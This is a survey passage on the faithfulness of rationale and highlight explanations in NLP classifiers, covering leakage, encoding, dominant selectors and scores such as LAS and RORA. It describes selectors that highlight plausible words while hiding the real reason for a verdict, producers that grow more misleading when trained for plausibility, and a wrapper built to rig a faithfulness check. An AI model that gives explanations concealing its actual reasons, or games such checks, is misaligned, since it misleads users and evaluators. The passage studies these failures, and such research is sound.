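*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) also defines encoding by a conditional dependence that makes a selection more predictive than its values alone. Oosterhuis and colleagues add a matching condition for the hidden features and prove that both conditions hold exactly when the probability of a selection depends only on the values inside it. If two inputs agree on the selected features, the producer must be equally likely to make that selection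 for both.

They illustrate leakage with two independent coin tosses as the input and the number of heads as the label. The producer shows the first coin if there are two heads, the second if there is one, and nothing if there are none. The answerer can then get every case right by noting which coin is shown, if any, and sees an average of only 0.75 coins per case. An answerer that used only the coins' values would need to see both.

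REAL-X also leaks by this standard. Oosterhuis and colleagues set up a task with ten binary features and computed the lowest error that any selection of a given size could achieve without leakage. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all had lower error, which is possible only if their selections carry extra information. Ellinson and colleagues, however, list REAL-X as free of leakage.

The coins suggest how both can be partly right. REAL-X's answerer learns the true probabilities from random masks, so when both coins are hidden, its best guess is one head, with probability one half. The producer sees both coins. With a penalty of 0.5 per coin shown and natural logarithms, its best policy is to show both coins when there are two heads or none, and to show nothing when there is exactly one. The answerer is then right every time, although it is guessing in half the cases. It never learned a code,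 but the producer hides the coins exactly when the guess is correct.

SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), which Oosterhuis and colleagues propose, prevents this by limiting what the producer sees. All features start hidden. At each step, the producer uses only the features it has already revealed to decide whether to reveal more or stop, and it can never hide a feature again. Once it stops, the answerer works from the revealed features. The values that remain hidden cannot influence the selection because the producer never sees them.

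On the ten-feature task, SUWR came close to the computed limit without crossing it. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, it was more accurate than REAL-X for the same number of pixels or patches. It classified one pair of trousers correctly from two small patches. A method that selects the same pixels for every image was also more accurate than REAL-X. Like SUWR, this method cannot send a code, because a fixed mask carries no information. On the digits, it nearly matched SUWR with more than about thirty pixels.

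The drawback of SUWR is that the producer must choose the first feature before any of the input is visible, so it has to choose in the same way for every input. This is reasonable for digits centered in a frame, because the middle of the image is usually informative. But any given position in a film review could hold any word, so a producer that may not read the review before choosing cannot go straight to "disappointed" and may have to reveal a lot of irrelevant text first. Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that all leak-free selection must work this way when every combination of feature values is possible. If they are right, a highlighter that reads the whole text before choosing cannot in general meet their standard, even when its answerer has never learned a code.

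## A selector that decides first and then picks supporting words

A selector that reads the whole text can control the answer without using a code. It can reach a verdict for one reason, then highlight ordinary words that support the same verdict for a different reason. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the accepted definition of a faithful highlight allows this because it concerns only what the answerer received. A highlight can therefore be faithful in this sense and still mislead its readers.

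They also criticize highlights that act as codes, using the name Trojan explanation for a highlight that carries information in a way its readers would not expect, as the one-pixel code for digits did. A text highlighter could mark the start of positive reviews and the end of negative ones, or commas for one label and periods for another. A news highlighter could also mark words that indicate the topic for every topic except sport, so that a highlight without such words would mean sport.

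A selector can learn to signal the class through the position of the text it selects, even if nobody designed it to. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) describes rationale networks that in most cases ended up selecting the first sentence for one class and any sentence but the first for the other. The researchers had to discard versions of a network whose highlights fell in clearly different places for the two classes.

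### Predicting the decision from the mask alone

Jacovi and Goldberg trained a network to predict a system's answer from the mask alone, without any of the words. In another test, they used only simple counts from the highlighted text, such as the number of commas, dashes, capital letters and words. The table shows the percentage of answers predicted correctly in each test for Lei and colleagues' jointly trained system and for FRESH, which trains its classifiers separately.

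| Dataset | Chance | Mask: Lei | Mask: FRESH | Counts: full text | Counts: Lei | Counts: FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: film reviews | 50 | 69.1 | 54.2 | 51.2 | 57.8 | 52.5 |
| Elec: product reviews | 50 | 60.8 | 58.4 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 57.7 |
| AGNews: news topics | 25 | 41.4 | 35.4 | 41.4 | 46.8 | 43.3 |

On these datasets, the mask predicted more of the jointly trained system's answers than of FRESH's, as one would expect if joint training encourages codes. The order was reversed on a dataset of clinical-trial findings, where the mask predicted 38.9% of FRESH's answers and 33.5% of the jointly trained system's, with chance at 33.3%.

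A score above chance means that the mask contains information about the answer, but it does not prove that the answerer used that information, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. A producer that does not choose the answer first could also create such a mask. For example, if people who dislike a film tend to save their complaint for the end, a producer that marks complaints will mark the ends of negative reviews. The mask also has one entry per word, so it reveals the length of the text, which may differ between news topics. "Chance" here means guessing evenly among the labels. If a system answered "positive" 60% of the time, always guessing "positive" would score 60% without looking at any mask.

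The test with counts is easier to interpret because it has a baseline. On AGNews, counts from FRESH's highlights predicted its answers 18 points better than chance, but only two points better than the same counts from the full text. Most of that information was therefore in the articles before FRESH selected anything. The mask test has no such baseline, so some of the 69.1% on IMDB may not be evidence that the selector decided first.

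A low score would not clear a system either, since the network reading the mask might miss a code that the answerer had learned.

To see what the answerer itself had learned, Liu and colleagues first trained one on a randomly chosen tenth of each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews, while a classifier trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. The fragments evidently held little sentiment, and the answerer relied on something else in them. But it did not generalize well to new reviews, which suggests memorization more than a pattern introduced by a producer.

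Their more relevant test used an attacker, a second producer trained to pick words from a review that make the answerer return the wrong label. If the answerer has learned that a highlighted period means "positive", the attacker can highlight a period in a negative review. The attacks had a high success rate against the standard jointly trained system, though some may have used real evidence, because a negative review can contain praise. Liu and colleagues then trained the answerer to assign equal probability to both labels when given the attacker's selections, and the success rate fell to around 50%. The producer's highlights also overlapped more with human ones. With about a tenth of the words selected, the overlap score for beer appearance rose from 48.8 to 57.8 out of 100.

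### "Iran" behind "disappointed"

A dominant selector can manipulate the answer without any such pattern. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is the review from the first section, whose writer was disappointed that a film about the history of Iran was so short. Suppose "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative label in the training data than "disappointed", because people also write "not disappointed". The selector picks "negative" because of "Iran". But it has learned to imitate human highlights, and people tend not to cite a country as a reason for disliking a film, so it highlights "disappointed" instead. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the answer to "positive", but the user sees only "disappointed" highlighted, so the model seems to have misread that word.

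An example with invented numbers shows how the answerer comes to follow the producer's decision. Suppose 1,000 reviews contain "disappointed", and 600 are negative and 400 positive, so the word alone makes a negative label 60% likely. In 300 of these reviews, the producer also detects hidden evidence, such as a mention of Iran, and 270 of them are negative. The producer highlights "disappointed" in these 300 reviews and something else in the other 700.

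A jointly trained answerer receives "disappointed" only in the 300 reviews, so it learns

p(negative | "disappointed" is highlighted) = 270 / 300 = 0.90.

The word "disappointed" alone supports a confidence of only 600 / 1,000 = 0.60. The extra confidence comes from "Iran", which the answerer never received. "Disappointed" has become as useful for the answerer's accuracy as the hidden evidence. Training for accuracy therefore doesn't push the producer to reveal "Iran", and training on human highlights favors leaving it out.

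An answerer trained on random subsets, like the one in REAL-X, would not learn this association. Random masks reveal "disappointed" regardless of what else the review contains, so the answerer learns 0.60. That is still more than half, so both answerers call all 300 reviews negative and are correct on 270 of them. Their accuracy is the same, but their average log loss on those reviews differs, at 0.33 for a confidence of 0.90 and 0.55 for 0.60. The verdict would change only if fewer than half of all reviews containing "disappointed" were negative, for example 45%.

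In real reviews, a single word is often not enough to convey the verdict. Hsia and colleagues used a producer that picked words to fit a label it already had. EVAL-X was right only 61.5% of the time when given one such word, but did much better with ten or more, as the previous section described. Such an evaluator is therefore more likely to detect a dominant selector when the highlight is very short than when it has room for several supporting words.

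Liu and colleagues' attack-based training is not designed to remove this problem. They prove that, under idealized conditions, their answerer would still treat real evidence as evidence with at least 75% confidence, provided that the evidence appears at least as often in reviews with the matching label as in others. "Disappointed" meets this condition in the invented example, so the answerer could still return "negative" with more confidence than the word justifies.

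### What readers assume a highlight means

Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to a mismatch between a system's causal chain and the intent that people read into it. The causal chain is the series of steps that produced the answer. Here, the producer hid some words and the answerer classified the rest. When people explain behavior, they usually add an intent, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, participants even attributed emotions and intentions to simple shapes in an animation. Jacovi and Goldberg call this habit social attribution. They argue that developers should first work out what intent users will attribute to an explanation, and then constrain the system to behave accordingly.

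Users may read a highlight as a summary, assuming that its producer chose the words before an answer was decided, favored no answer, and included everything that informed the decision. Or they may read it as evidence chosen after the decision to support it. Either way, they expect the highlighted words to be enough to reach the answer.

The difference matters when a text contains evidence for both answers. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a review that calls a book holder sturdy and "nice" but a little expensive, with clamps that tend to fall off. They imagine two systems that both answer "positive", one highlighting only "nice" and the other highlighting points from across the review. A user cannot tell from "nice" whether sturdiness mattered, because the producer must have weighed other parts of the review before choosing that word. The architecture does not guarantee that the longer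 highlight is a fair summary either, though it looks like one and the user may feel safer relying on it.

A select-then-predict system can't guarantee that its highlight is either evidence for an earlier decision or a neutral summary. By design, it selects before it predicts, so the highlight is not evidence for an earlier decision. But if the producer has already determined the answer, the highlight is not a neutral summary either. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a producer with no access to the final task could be a true summarizer, but they knew of no model with that property. The overdose system described earlier comes closer than most because its extractor was not trained on the verdict.

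Training the producer to make its highlights more convincing could make the problem worse. Someone who consults an AI system wants to understand its decision, but a producer trained for plausibility learns to show reasons that people accept. In the film review, that training leads the producer to hide "Iran". For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

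### Predict-select-verify

Their alternative reverses the order so that a highlight can serve as evidence.

1. The answerer reads the full text x and gives an answer, ŷ = m_p(x).
2. The producer selects a highlight h to support that answer.
3. The answerer runs again on the highlighted words alone. The highlight passes if the answer is the same, m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

The producer cannot influence the answer, because the answerer has already given it. The system is exactly as accurate as the full-text classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that this design rules out Trojan highlights and dominant selectors.

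However, it gives up the access guarantee. Suppose the full-text classifier calls the film review negative because of "Iran". The producer proposes "disappointed", the classifier rates that word 60% likely to be negative, and the highlight passes the check. The user sees the same verdict and highlighted word as before, and "Iran" is still hidden. The producer no longer manipulates the answer, but the answerer now uses the undisclosed reason. Jacovi and Goldberg do not promise that the highlight will include all the evidence the answerer considered. The check shows only that the highlighted text leads to the same answer.

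Many other highlights may pass the same check. Hsia and colleagues measured how the confidence of BERT classifiers changed when they received only a tenth of the words. On film reviews, confidence in the original label fell by an average of 0.11 with the words with the highest attention weights, and by only 0.06 with random words. A random highlight of a long review would therefore often pass. On questions about passages, random words lowered confidence by 0.39, so the check would reject more random highlights.

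A developer could also rig the check. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper around a classifier that detected whether the input was a highlight or a full document. It left the answers to full documents unchanged, but returned complete confidence in the original label when given a highlight for that label. With this wrapper, average confidence on random highlights of film reviews was 0.12 higher than on the full reviews.

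Explanation scores can make removing the bottleneck look like an improvement. In *This Reads Like That*, Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) built a film-review classifier that reads the whole sentence and extracts important words afterwards. Deleting those words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 52.9 percentage points, compared with 19.1 for the older system of Lei and colleagues. The answerer in the older system receives only the highlighted words, so it cannot have used others. Fanconi and colleagues took the difference in scores as a sign that only their method shows the full set of words behind a prediction, but the older system's lower score may instead mean that its producer can find other supporting words once the first ones are gone.

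### Asking why one answer and not another

Jacovi and Goldberg also propose a more demanding version of their method, called contrastive highlights. It assumes that people who ask "why this?" usually mean "why this and not that?" The user picks an alternative answer and highlights the words that seem to support it. If the classifier does not choose the alternative from those words, the user learns that it does not treat them as evidence for that answer. If it does, a search finds the fewest words that must be added to the highlight to restore the original answer.

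In one example, a classifier labeled a business story about a fault in Siemens cellphones as science and technology. The search showed that it would have chosen "business" from the body of the story without the title. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the title was enough to change the label to science and technology. For a developer, this is more useful than a list of technical words that support the wrong label, because it identifies the words that changed the label from right to wrong.

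The same procedure could reveal that the classifier relied on "Iran". A user who thinks the film review is positive might highlight "Interesting movie", and the classifier might also classify those words as positive. If adding "Iran" turned the answer negative and adding "disappointed" did not, the user would have found the hidden reason. But if either word were enough, the search might return "disappointed", which is harmless. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the method with examples but do not test whether it helps users.

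### Replies and later tests

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, agree about the problem but object that contrastive highlights require the classifier to answer from text full of gaps, which is unlike anything it normally reads, so its answers may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg had partly anticipated this objection by choosing models such as BERT, which learn by filling in missing words, and by also training them on randomly highlighted text. This makes the gaps familiar but doesn't ensure that the classifier uses a fragment the same way it used the full text.

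Zheng and colleagues want the rationale to come before the prediction, from a producer that gathers relevant evidence on all sides and whose choices people can understand. To show why the second condition matters, they describe how to disguise an ordinary classifier as a rationale system. The classifier labels the full text positive or negative. A simple rule then highlights the first word if the label is positive and the first two if it is negative, and an answerer learns to infer the label from the number of highlighted words. To make the highlights look reasonable, the developer changes the rule to pick the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the label. The developer then trains a single network to imitate the classifier and the rule together. This network looks like a normal producer, and an auditor would find no separate classifier inside it.

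They also tested how well people can understand real producers. For two jointly trained systems, they replaced single words in film-review sentences with close synonyms, such as "narrative" for "story". Among replacements that left the system's answer unchanged, 33.5% changed the highlights in one system and 22.6% did in the other. In the less stable system, more than 70% of the highlight changes affected words other than the one replaced.

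This shows how hard the producers' selections are to follow. It does not show that their selections concealed a decision, since several sets of words may support an answer equally well. Graduate students with machine-learning experience studied ten examples, then tried to match highlights to the original and edited versions of sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, when guessing would give about 40. The study was small and both systems were weak, with accuracy below 50% on a five-way task.

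More recent work treats a dominant selector as a form of encoding. Puli and colleagues define a non-encoding explanation as one that contains all the informative inputs that went into producing it. A highlight of "disappointed" chosen because of "Iran" is an encoding explanation because it omits "Iran", even though the meaning of "disappointed" supports the verdict. Puli and colleagues prove that scores based on FRESH, ROAR and EVAL-X do not reliably rank non-encoding explanations above encoding ones, and they propose a score called STRIPE-X that does. Using STRIPE-X, they also found encoding in explanations that a large language model generated for the sentiment of film reviews.

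## Written explanations as the only input: commonsense questions and textual inference

A highlighter can only pass on words that are already in the input, so it can't supply a missing fact that the answer depends on. Wiegreffe and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question, "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". No selection of words from the question explains why "have fun" is right. A crowdworker asked for a reason supplied the missing fact: "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time".

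A producer that writes its own text can add facts like this one, rephrase the input to favor one answer, or state the answer. The access guarantee still holds, but a reader learns less from it, because a highlighted word was in the input, whereas a written rationale may contain claims that are false or irrelevant. Written text also leaves far more room to pass on an answer. Twelve words from a vocabulary of 12,000 can carry up to about 160 bits, and a choice among three options needs only 1.6. The producer doesn't need a secret code like the pixel positions, because it can write "they want to have fun".

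### Early designs

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, built one of the first pipelines of this kind for textual inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Crowdworkers who knew the correct label wrote explanations for about 570,000 sentence pairs. One network then learned to write explanations from the sentence pairs, and another learned to predict the label from the explanation alone.

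The pipeline was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 84.0% for a model that chose a label from the sentences and then explained it. When the label was right, the pipeline's explanation was correct in 64% of the cases checked by hand, against 35% for the other model. Camburu and colleagues concluded that the pipeline was more likely to have the right reasons for its correct labels. The comparison somewhat favors the pipeline, because they tuned the other model for label accuracy and not for its explanations.

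In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) objected that a producer has to work out the correct label before explaining it. Explanations for different labels also tend to differ in form. "X implies Y" suggests entailment, and "just because X doesn't mean Y" suggests an open question, whatever X and Y are. The answerer may therefore only need to recognize the form, in which case the producer has already chosen the label.

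They trained three producers instead, each to argue for a different label, and had the answerer choose after reading all three explanations. Every label has an explanation in its usual form, so the form no longer reveals the answer. This system was right 88.1% of the time using only the explanations. A rebuilt version of the earlier pipeline scored 86.2%, and a classifier that read the sentences scored 91.5%. The bottleneck reduced accuracy much more on a different collection of sentence pairs, where the system scored 61.3% and the classifier 79.3%.

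Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected the CoS-E explanations in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. Their system, CAGE, writes an explanation and gives it to a classifier along with the question, so the explanation is not a true bottleneck. The explanations raised accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6% on questions with three options. On a later version of the question set, with five options, accuracy was slightly lower with explanations (55.7%) than without them (56.7%).

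### What the answerer loses without the question

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the effect of hiding the question by training several copies of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, on different inputs and outputs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. On CoS-E, the answerer always received the answer options, even when it did not see the question.

| What the answer comes from | e-SNLI | CoS-E, three options | CoS-E, five options |
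|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanation only | 97.7 | 84.8 | 68.6 |
| Input and human explanation | 98.7 | 90.4 | 80.8 |
| Model-written explanation only | 89.1 | 53.5 | 45.5 |
| Input only | 91.0 | 69.2 | 61.8 |
| Input only, with answer and explanation written together | 90.8 | 64.8 | 55.6 |

Adding the question to a human explanation raised accuracy by 5.6 points on the easier version of CoS-E and by 12.2 on the harder one. These explanations came from people who knew the correct answer, so poor writing by a model can't account for the difference.

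The hamburger example shows how a good explanation can be insufficient. An answerer that receives only the remark about a good time will probably pick "have fun", but it is matching the remark to an option without the question. If the question had been what might spoil the evening, the same remark and options could have appeared with "indigestion" as the answer. Camburu and colleagues had noticed the same problem in textual inference. "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

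On e-SNLI the gain was only about one point, probably because Camburu and colleagues had asked for explanations that made sense on their own. They preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". Wiegreffe and colleagues doubt that asking for such explanations is a general solution, since it requires people to explain things unnaturally.

The full pipeline, in which a model writes the explanation, scored about 16 points lower on both versions of CoS-E than answering directly from the question. The producer had little to learn from, since the easier version has 7,610 training examples and 6,387 different answer options, whereas e-SNLI has about 549,000 examples and three labels.

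Wiegreffe and colleagues also took explanations from the joint model, which writes its answer before its explanation, and gave them to the answerer that sees no question. The answerer's accuracy rose from 53.5% to 62.0% with three options and from 45.5% to 53.2% with five. They concluded that explanations are better when the model writes them for a particular label. But the answerer would also improve if the joint model merely repeated its answer in the explanation. For the hamburger question, the joint model chose "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do".

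They then tested whether the joint model's answers and explanations are at least connected. When they added random noise to the input, both stayed stable up to about the same noise level and then broke down. Removing the words that mattered most for the answer also damaged the explanation more than removing random words did. They acknowledge that a faithful explanation must pass such tests, but that passing does not prove faithfulness.

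### Hiding the question or showing it

Hiding the question from the answerer changes its task and encourages the producer to put the answer in the rationale, since that is the surest way to make the rationale sufficient. Showing the question restores the original task but lets the answerer answer directly from the question, without using the rationale.

Kumar and Talukdar found both obvious and hidden signs of this direct path when they also let their answerer read the sentences. One version received the three explanations as a single text. Its accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.2% when the researchers deleted the explanations, so it had hardly used them.

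Another version scored each label separately, using the sentences and the explanation for that label. Deleting the explanations made the input identical for all three labels, so accuracy fell to 33.8%, roughly chance. That drop doesn't show whether the answerer used what the explanations said, so Kumar and Talukdar replaced each one with an explanation of the same type from a random sentence pair. Accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. The answerer had apparently used the form of the explanation to identify the label it was scoring, and then judged that label from the sentences.

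They fixed this by training the answerer to prefer explanations that belonged to the sentences over mismatched ones of the same type. Accuracy with the original explanations stayed at 91.3%, and the same swap now reduced it to 35.3%. They concede that the answerer could still learn other shortcuts.

A rationale can still affect the answer when the classifier also sees the question. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote the explanations for 50 questions to be misleading, their classifier's accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. The explanations clearly had an effect, but the design did not guarantee it.

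*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) compared explaining before and after the answer in models that could see the input throughout. Explaining first did not improve measured faithfulness, perhaps because the models could do the tasks without reasoning in advance. In *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, the study described earlier, Llama-3.1 scored .812 when it received the report and an explanation written beforehand, and .779 when it wrote the explanation and prediction together. Wiegreffe and colleagues had found that the pipeline did worse. The overdose researchers think the results differ because their classifier could still read the report.

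### PINTO: training the answerer to need the rationale

In *PINTO*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) let the answerer read the question and try to make it depend on the rationale through training. The producer is a language model with 20 billion parameters, prompted with seven worked examples to write a rationale for every answer option. Its weights stay fixed, so it cannot learn a private code shared with the answerer. The answerer is a much smaller T5 model that reads the question, the options and the rationales.

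During training, the answerer also practices on damaged rationales. Sometimes the researchers hide the rationale completely, and sometimes they replace 30% of its tokens (words or parts of words) with random ones. In these cases they soften the target, mixing the usual one Q, which puts all the probability on the correct answer, with an even spread U over the options:

Q′ = (1 − ε)Q + εU.

With five options and an ε of 0.5, for example, the target probability is 0.6 for the correct answer and 0.1 for each of the others. The answerer should therefore become less confident when it has no usable rationale.

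PINTO correctly answered 61.7% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, the dataset on which CoS-E is built. The same answering model scored 58.7% without rationales and 59.5% with rationales but ordinary training. PINTO also had the highest accuracy among the T5-based systems on three other datasets.

However, another test suggests that PINTO's answers still depend mostly on the question. The researchers had the producer write rationales for a randomly chosen question while keeping the original answer options. With these irrelevant rationales, accuracy fell by only 2.62 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.55 on another dataset, OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues emphasize that these drops were larger than the 0.88 and 0.35 points with ordinary training. But PINTO was still right about 59% of the time on CommonsenseQA, slightly more often than the answerer that never had rationales.

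The training method helps explain this. Even the softened target gives the correct answer the highest probability, so the answerer learns to be less confident without a rationale but still learns to choose the correct answer.

### Measuring how much of the answer is in the text

If a rationale states the answer, the answerer's success says little about whether the reasoning was informative. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score, LAS, that tries to separate the two. They train a model called a simulator to predict the answers of the system under test. For each example they check whether the simulator predicts the answer ŷ correctly from the input x and explanation e together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough, they count it as leaking and set k to 1. Otherwise k is 0. For each group,

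LASₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ (1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]),

where the sum runs over the nₖ examples in the group, and 1[·] equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The final score gives the groups equal weight:

LAS = ½(LAS₀ + LAS₁).

Here is an example with invented numbers for 100 explanations.

| Group | Examples | Correct from input and explanation | Correct from input alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
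| Leaking | 80 | 78 | 62 | +20 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 8 | 10 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 86 | 72 | +14 points |

Overall, the explanations seem to improve prediction by 14 points. The LAS score is only 5 because it averages the 20-point gain from explanations that gave away the answer with the 10-point loss from those that did not.

Hase and colleagues scored human explanations at 14.7 on CommonsenseQA and 4.3 on textual inference. They estimated that about 85% of the explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the answer. They do not consider leaking a fault in itself, since a clear explanation often makes the answer obvious. But it makes the score fragile, because the roughly 3% of e-SNLI explanations that do not leak determine half the score on that dataset.

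The simulator also misses some leaks. Three of the researchers tried the same task and could predict the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the simulator had classed as not leaking.

LAS measures how well an explanation helps an observer predict the answer. A high score doesn't show that the explanation led to the answer, because an explanation written after the answer was chosen can also help the observer. Systems that wrote explanations for a given answer scored higher than those that explained before answering. Among systems that feed explanations to a separate answerer, the scores on CommonsenseQA were 10.3 and 3.8, respectively. PINTO scored 24.2 on that dataset, against 18.8 with ordinary training, even though irrelevant rationales changed few of its answers.

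Human ratings are also an unreliable guide, because crowdworkers rated explanations that leaked the answer slightly higher than those that did not. The averages were 2.58 against 2.44 out of 5 on CommonsenseQA and 3.21 against 3.02 on textual inference. Of the simulator's three checks, success from the explanation alone was the best predictor of these ratings. Training a producer to get higher ratings could therefore make it more likely to state the answer.

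### RORA: discounting the words that leak

LAS fails completely if every explanation leaks, because one of its two groups is then empty. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) instead tries to remove the value of the leaking words. Its method has three steps.

1. Train a small, simple model to predict the label from the rationale alone, and find the words it relies on most. A model this limited should pick up obvious giveaways and little of the reasoning.
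2. Have another model rewrite those words once for each possible label, leaving the rest of the rationale in place.
3. Train an evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to ignore whatever differs between them.

The score is the average gain in the log-probability of the correct label y over a model that receives no rationale:

RORA = E[log p(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x)].

Jiang and colleagues tested this on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The relevant facts are that he is a person and that people can ride horses. The table compares RORA with LAS and with the plain gain in accuracy from adding a rationale, which Wiegreffe and colleagues had used to measure quality. LAS ranges from −1 to 1 here.

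| Rationale | Accuracy gain | LAS | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | .138 | .024 | .115 |
| Relevant facts and the answer | .406 | undefined | .119 |
| Question and answer restated as a sentence | .376 | .131 | .043 |
| The answer only | .406 | undefined | .038 |

Only RORA scores both sets of facts above the empty restatements, and adding the answer to the facts hardly changes the score. A score of .115 means the facts typically multiplied the probability of the correct label by about 1.12.

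RORA's results also cast doubt on the quality of CoS-E's explanations. The human explanations in the five-option version scored .398, not much above the .325 for restating the question and answer. A newer set of human explanations for CommonsenseQA scored 1.30. Part of the 12-point loss that Wiegreffe and colleagues measured on the harder version may therefore be due to weak explanations, and they note that its annotations are noisy.

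RORA ranked four language models by their StrategyQA rationales in the same order as human judges did, but its correlation with human scores for individual rationales was only .36. The models were given the answers to explain, so the experiment tested whether their rationales were informative, not whether they were faithful. RORA also does not check whether a rationale is true.

### Leakage in recent models

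A rationale can leak the answer even without the obvious label words. *READER* (2026) describes a system that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text and gives a rationale. A simple outside classifier predicted the verdict from the rationale with a score of 0.9997 out of 1, and still scored 0.9982 with the words "AI" and "human" removed. *READER* presents this as evidence that the rationales agree with the verdicts, but by Hase and colleagues' definition, nearly all of them leak.

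Some leaks appear early in the text. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared reasoning that models wrote with and without the correct answer in view. Seeing the answer increased by 20.8 percentage points the share of texts that stated it within the first fifth. Models trained on texts written with the answer in view stated the correct answer early in 45% to 49% of their own solutions to mathematics problems, although they did not see it in advance. Models trained on reasoning written without the answer did so in about 36%. An early answer is therefore a warning sign, but not proof that the producer already knew it.

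Leakage can also distort comparisons between models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) ranked twelve models by how much their partial reasoning helped another model answer. After the researchers excluded partial texts that already contained the answer, six models moved by three or more places on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) locates the point at which a reasoning text first reveals the correct answer. On two of its three benchmarks, a language model identifies that point as the place where the text states the complete answer, so earlier strong hints do not count as leaks.

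A different approach tests whether an explanation helps predict what the model will do with another input. An explanation that repeats the answer is less useful here, because the answer may change. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested language models on inputs that differed in a limited number of features. Their explanations improved another model's predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and explanations from the best models corrected about a third of its errors. The models' reasoning texts gave similar results to the explanations written for users.

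## A question-answering student trained by an untrusted teacher

A written rationale can supply a fact that no highlight contains, but readers can't trace its claims back to the input. Eisenstein and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of written rationales and highlights in question answering. In their example, a passage retells the myth of Eshmun, and the question asks who revived him. The relevant sentence begins "The grieving goddess revived Eshmun" but never names the goddess. An ordinary highlighter would have to add an earlier sentence that introduces Astarte, and a reader would have to connect the two sentences.

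The markup-and-mask method first adds short notes in square brackets throughout the passage, then extracts a span from the annotated version. With the note added, the sentence begins "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun", which is enough to answer the question.

### Three steps to "Astarte"

The question-answering system, which Eisenstein and colleagues call the student, is a fine-tuned version of the language model mT5-XXL. It works in three steps.

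1. **Markup.** The student rewrites the passage sentence by sentence and adds notes on who or what each expression refers to, so "she" becomes "she [Astarte]". It does not receive the question.
2. **Selection.** The student receives the question and the annotated passage, and writes out one span, here the sentence about the grieving goddess.
3. **Answer.** The student receives the question and the span, without the passage, and returns "Astarte".

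One network performs all three steps, acting as the producer in the first two and the answerer in the third. The bottleneck depends only on what the network receives at each step. Because the question stays visible, the bottleneck provides the weaker form of the access guarantee.

### Training data from a model without a bottleneck

No dataset contained passages annotated in this way, so Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, as the teacher to generate the annotations. They did not train PaLM, but gave it three kinds of prompt.

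PaLM first annotated each passage, following five handwritten examples. It then received a question with the full annotated passage, quoted a sentence as its explanation and gave an answer. Finally, it answered again from the quoted sentence alone. Eisenstein and colleagues compared both answers with the correct one and discarded the example if either had an F1 score below 0.5.

F1 measures how many words two answers share:

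F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of words in the given answer that appear in the correct one, and R is the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the given one. If the correct answer is "Diego Velázquez" and PaLM returns "Velázquez", then P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The example survives, although it would fail a test of exact match.

The student then learned to imitate PaLM's notes and quoted sentences. For the answering step, its target was the correct answer from the dataset.

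### What the markup is worth

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the student on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and on QuoRef, whose questions require working out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. The table gives exact match and F1 as percentages.

| System | SQuAD | QuoRef |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of model, answering from the full passage | 83.2 / 92.8 | 80.4 / 85.8 |
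| Student with markup | 82.2 / 91.7 | 68.2 / 74.5 |
| Student without markup | 82.2 / 91.7 | 51.9 / 58.9 |
| Teacher, original passage | 73.7 / 86.2 | 57.9 / 66.7 |
| Teacher, annotated passage | 71.9 / 84.9 | 50.6 / 60.0 |

On SQuAD, the bottleneck lowered exact match by one point, with or without markup. On QuoRef, it lowered exact match by 28.5 points without markup and 12.2 with it. The student with markup also beat its teacher on both datasets, although the teacher had the whole passage when it answered. Fine-tuning on many correct answers probably explains this.

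The most common cause of the student's errors was a span that did not contain the correct answer. One question asks in which country Rakoto Frah's troupe won a gold medal. Only one sentence in the passage mentions the medal, and it doesn't name the country. A note could have added the country, but the markup step did not have the question, and noting the location of every event would make the passage much longer. The markup step also works from beginning to end, so its earlier notes cannot name a character whose name appears only in the last sentence.

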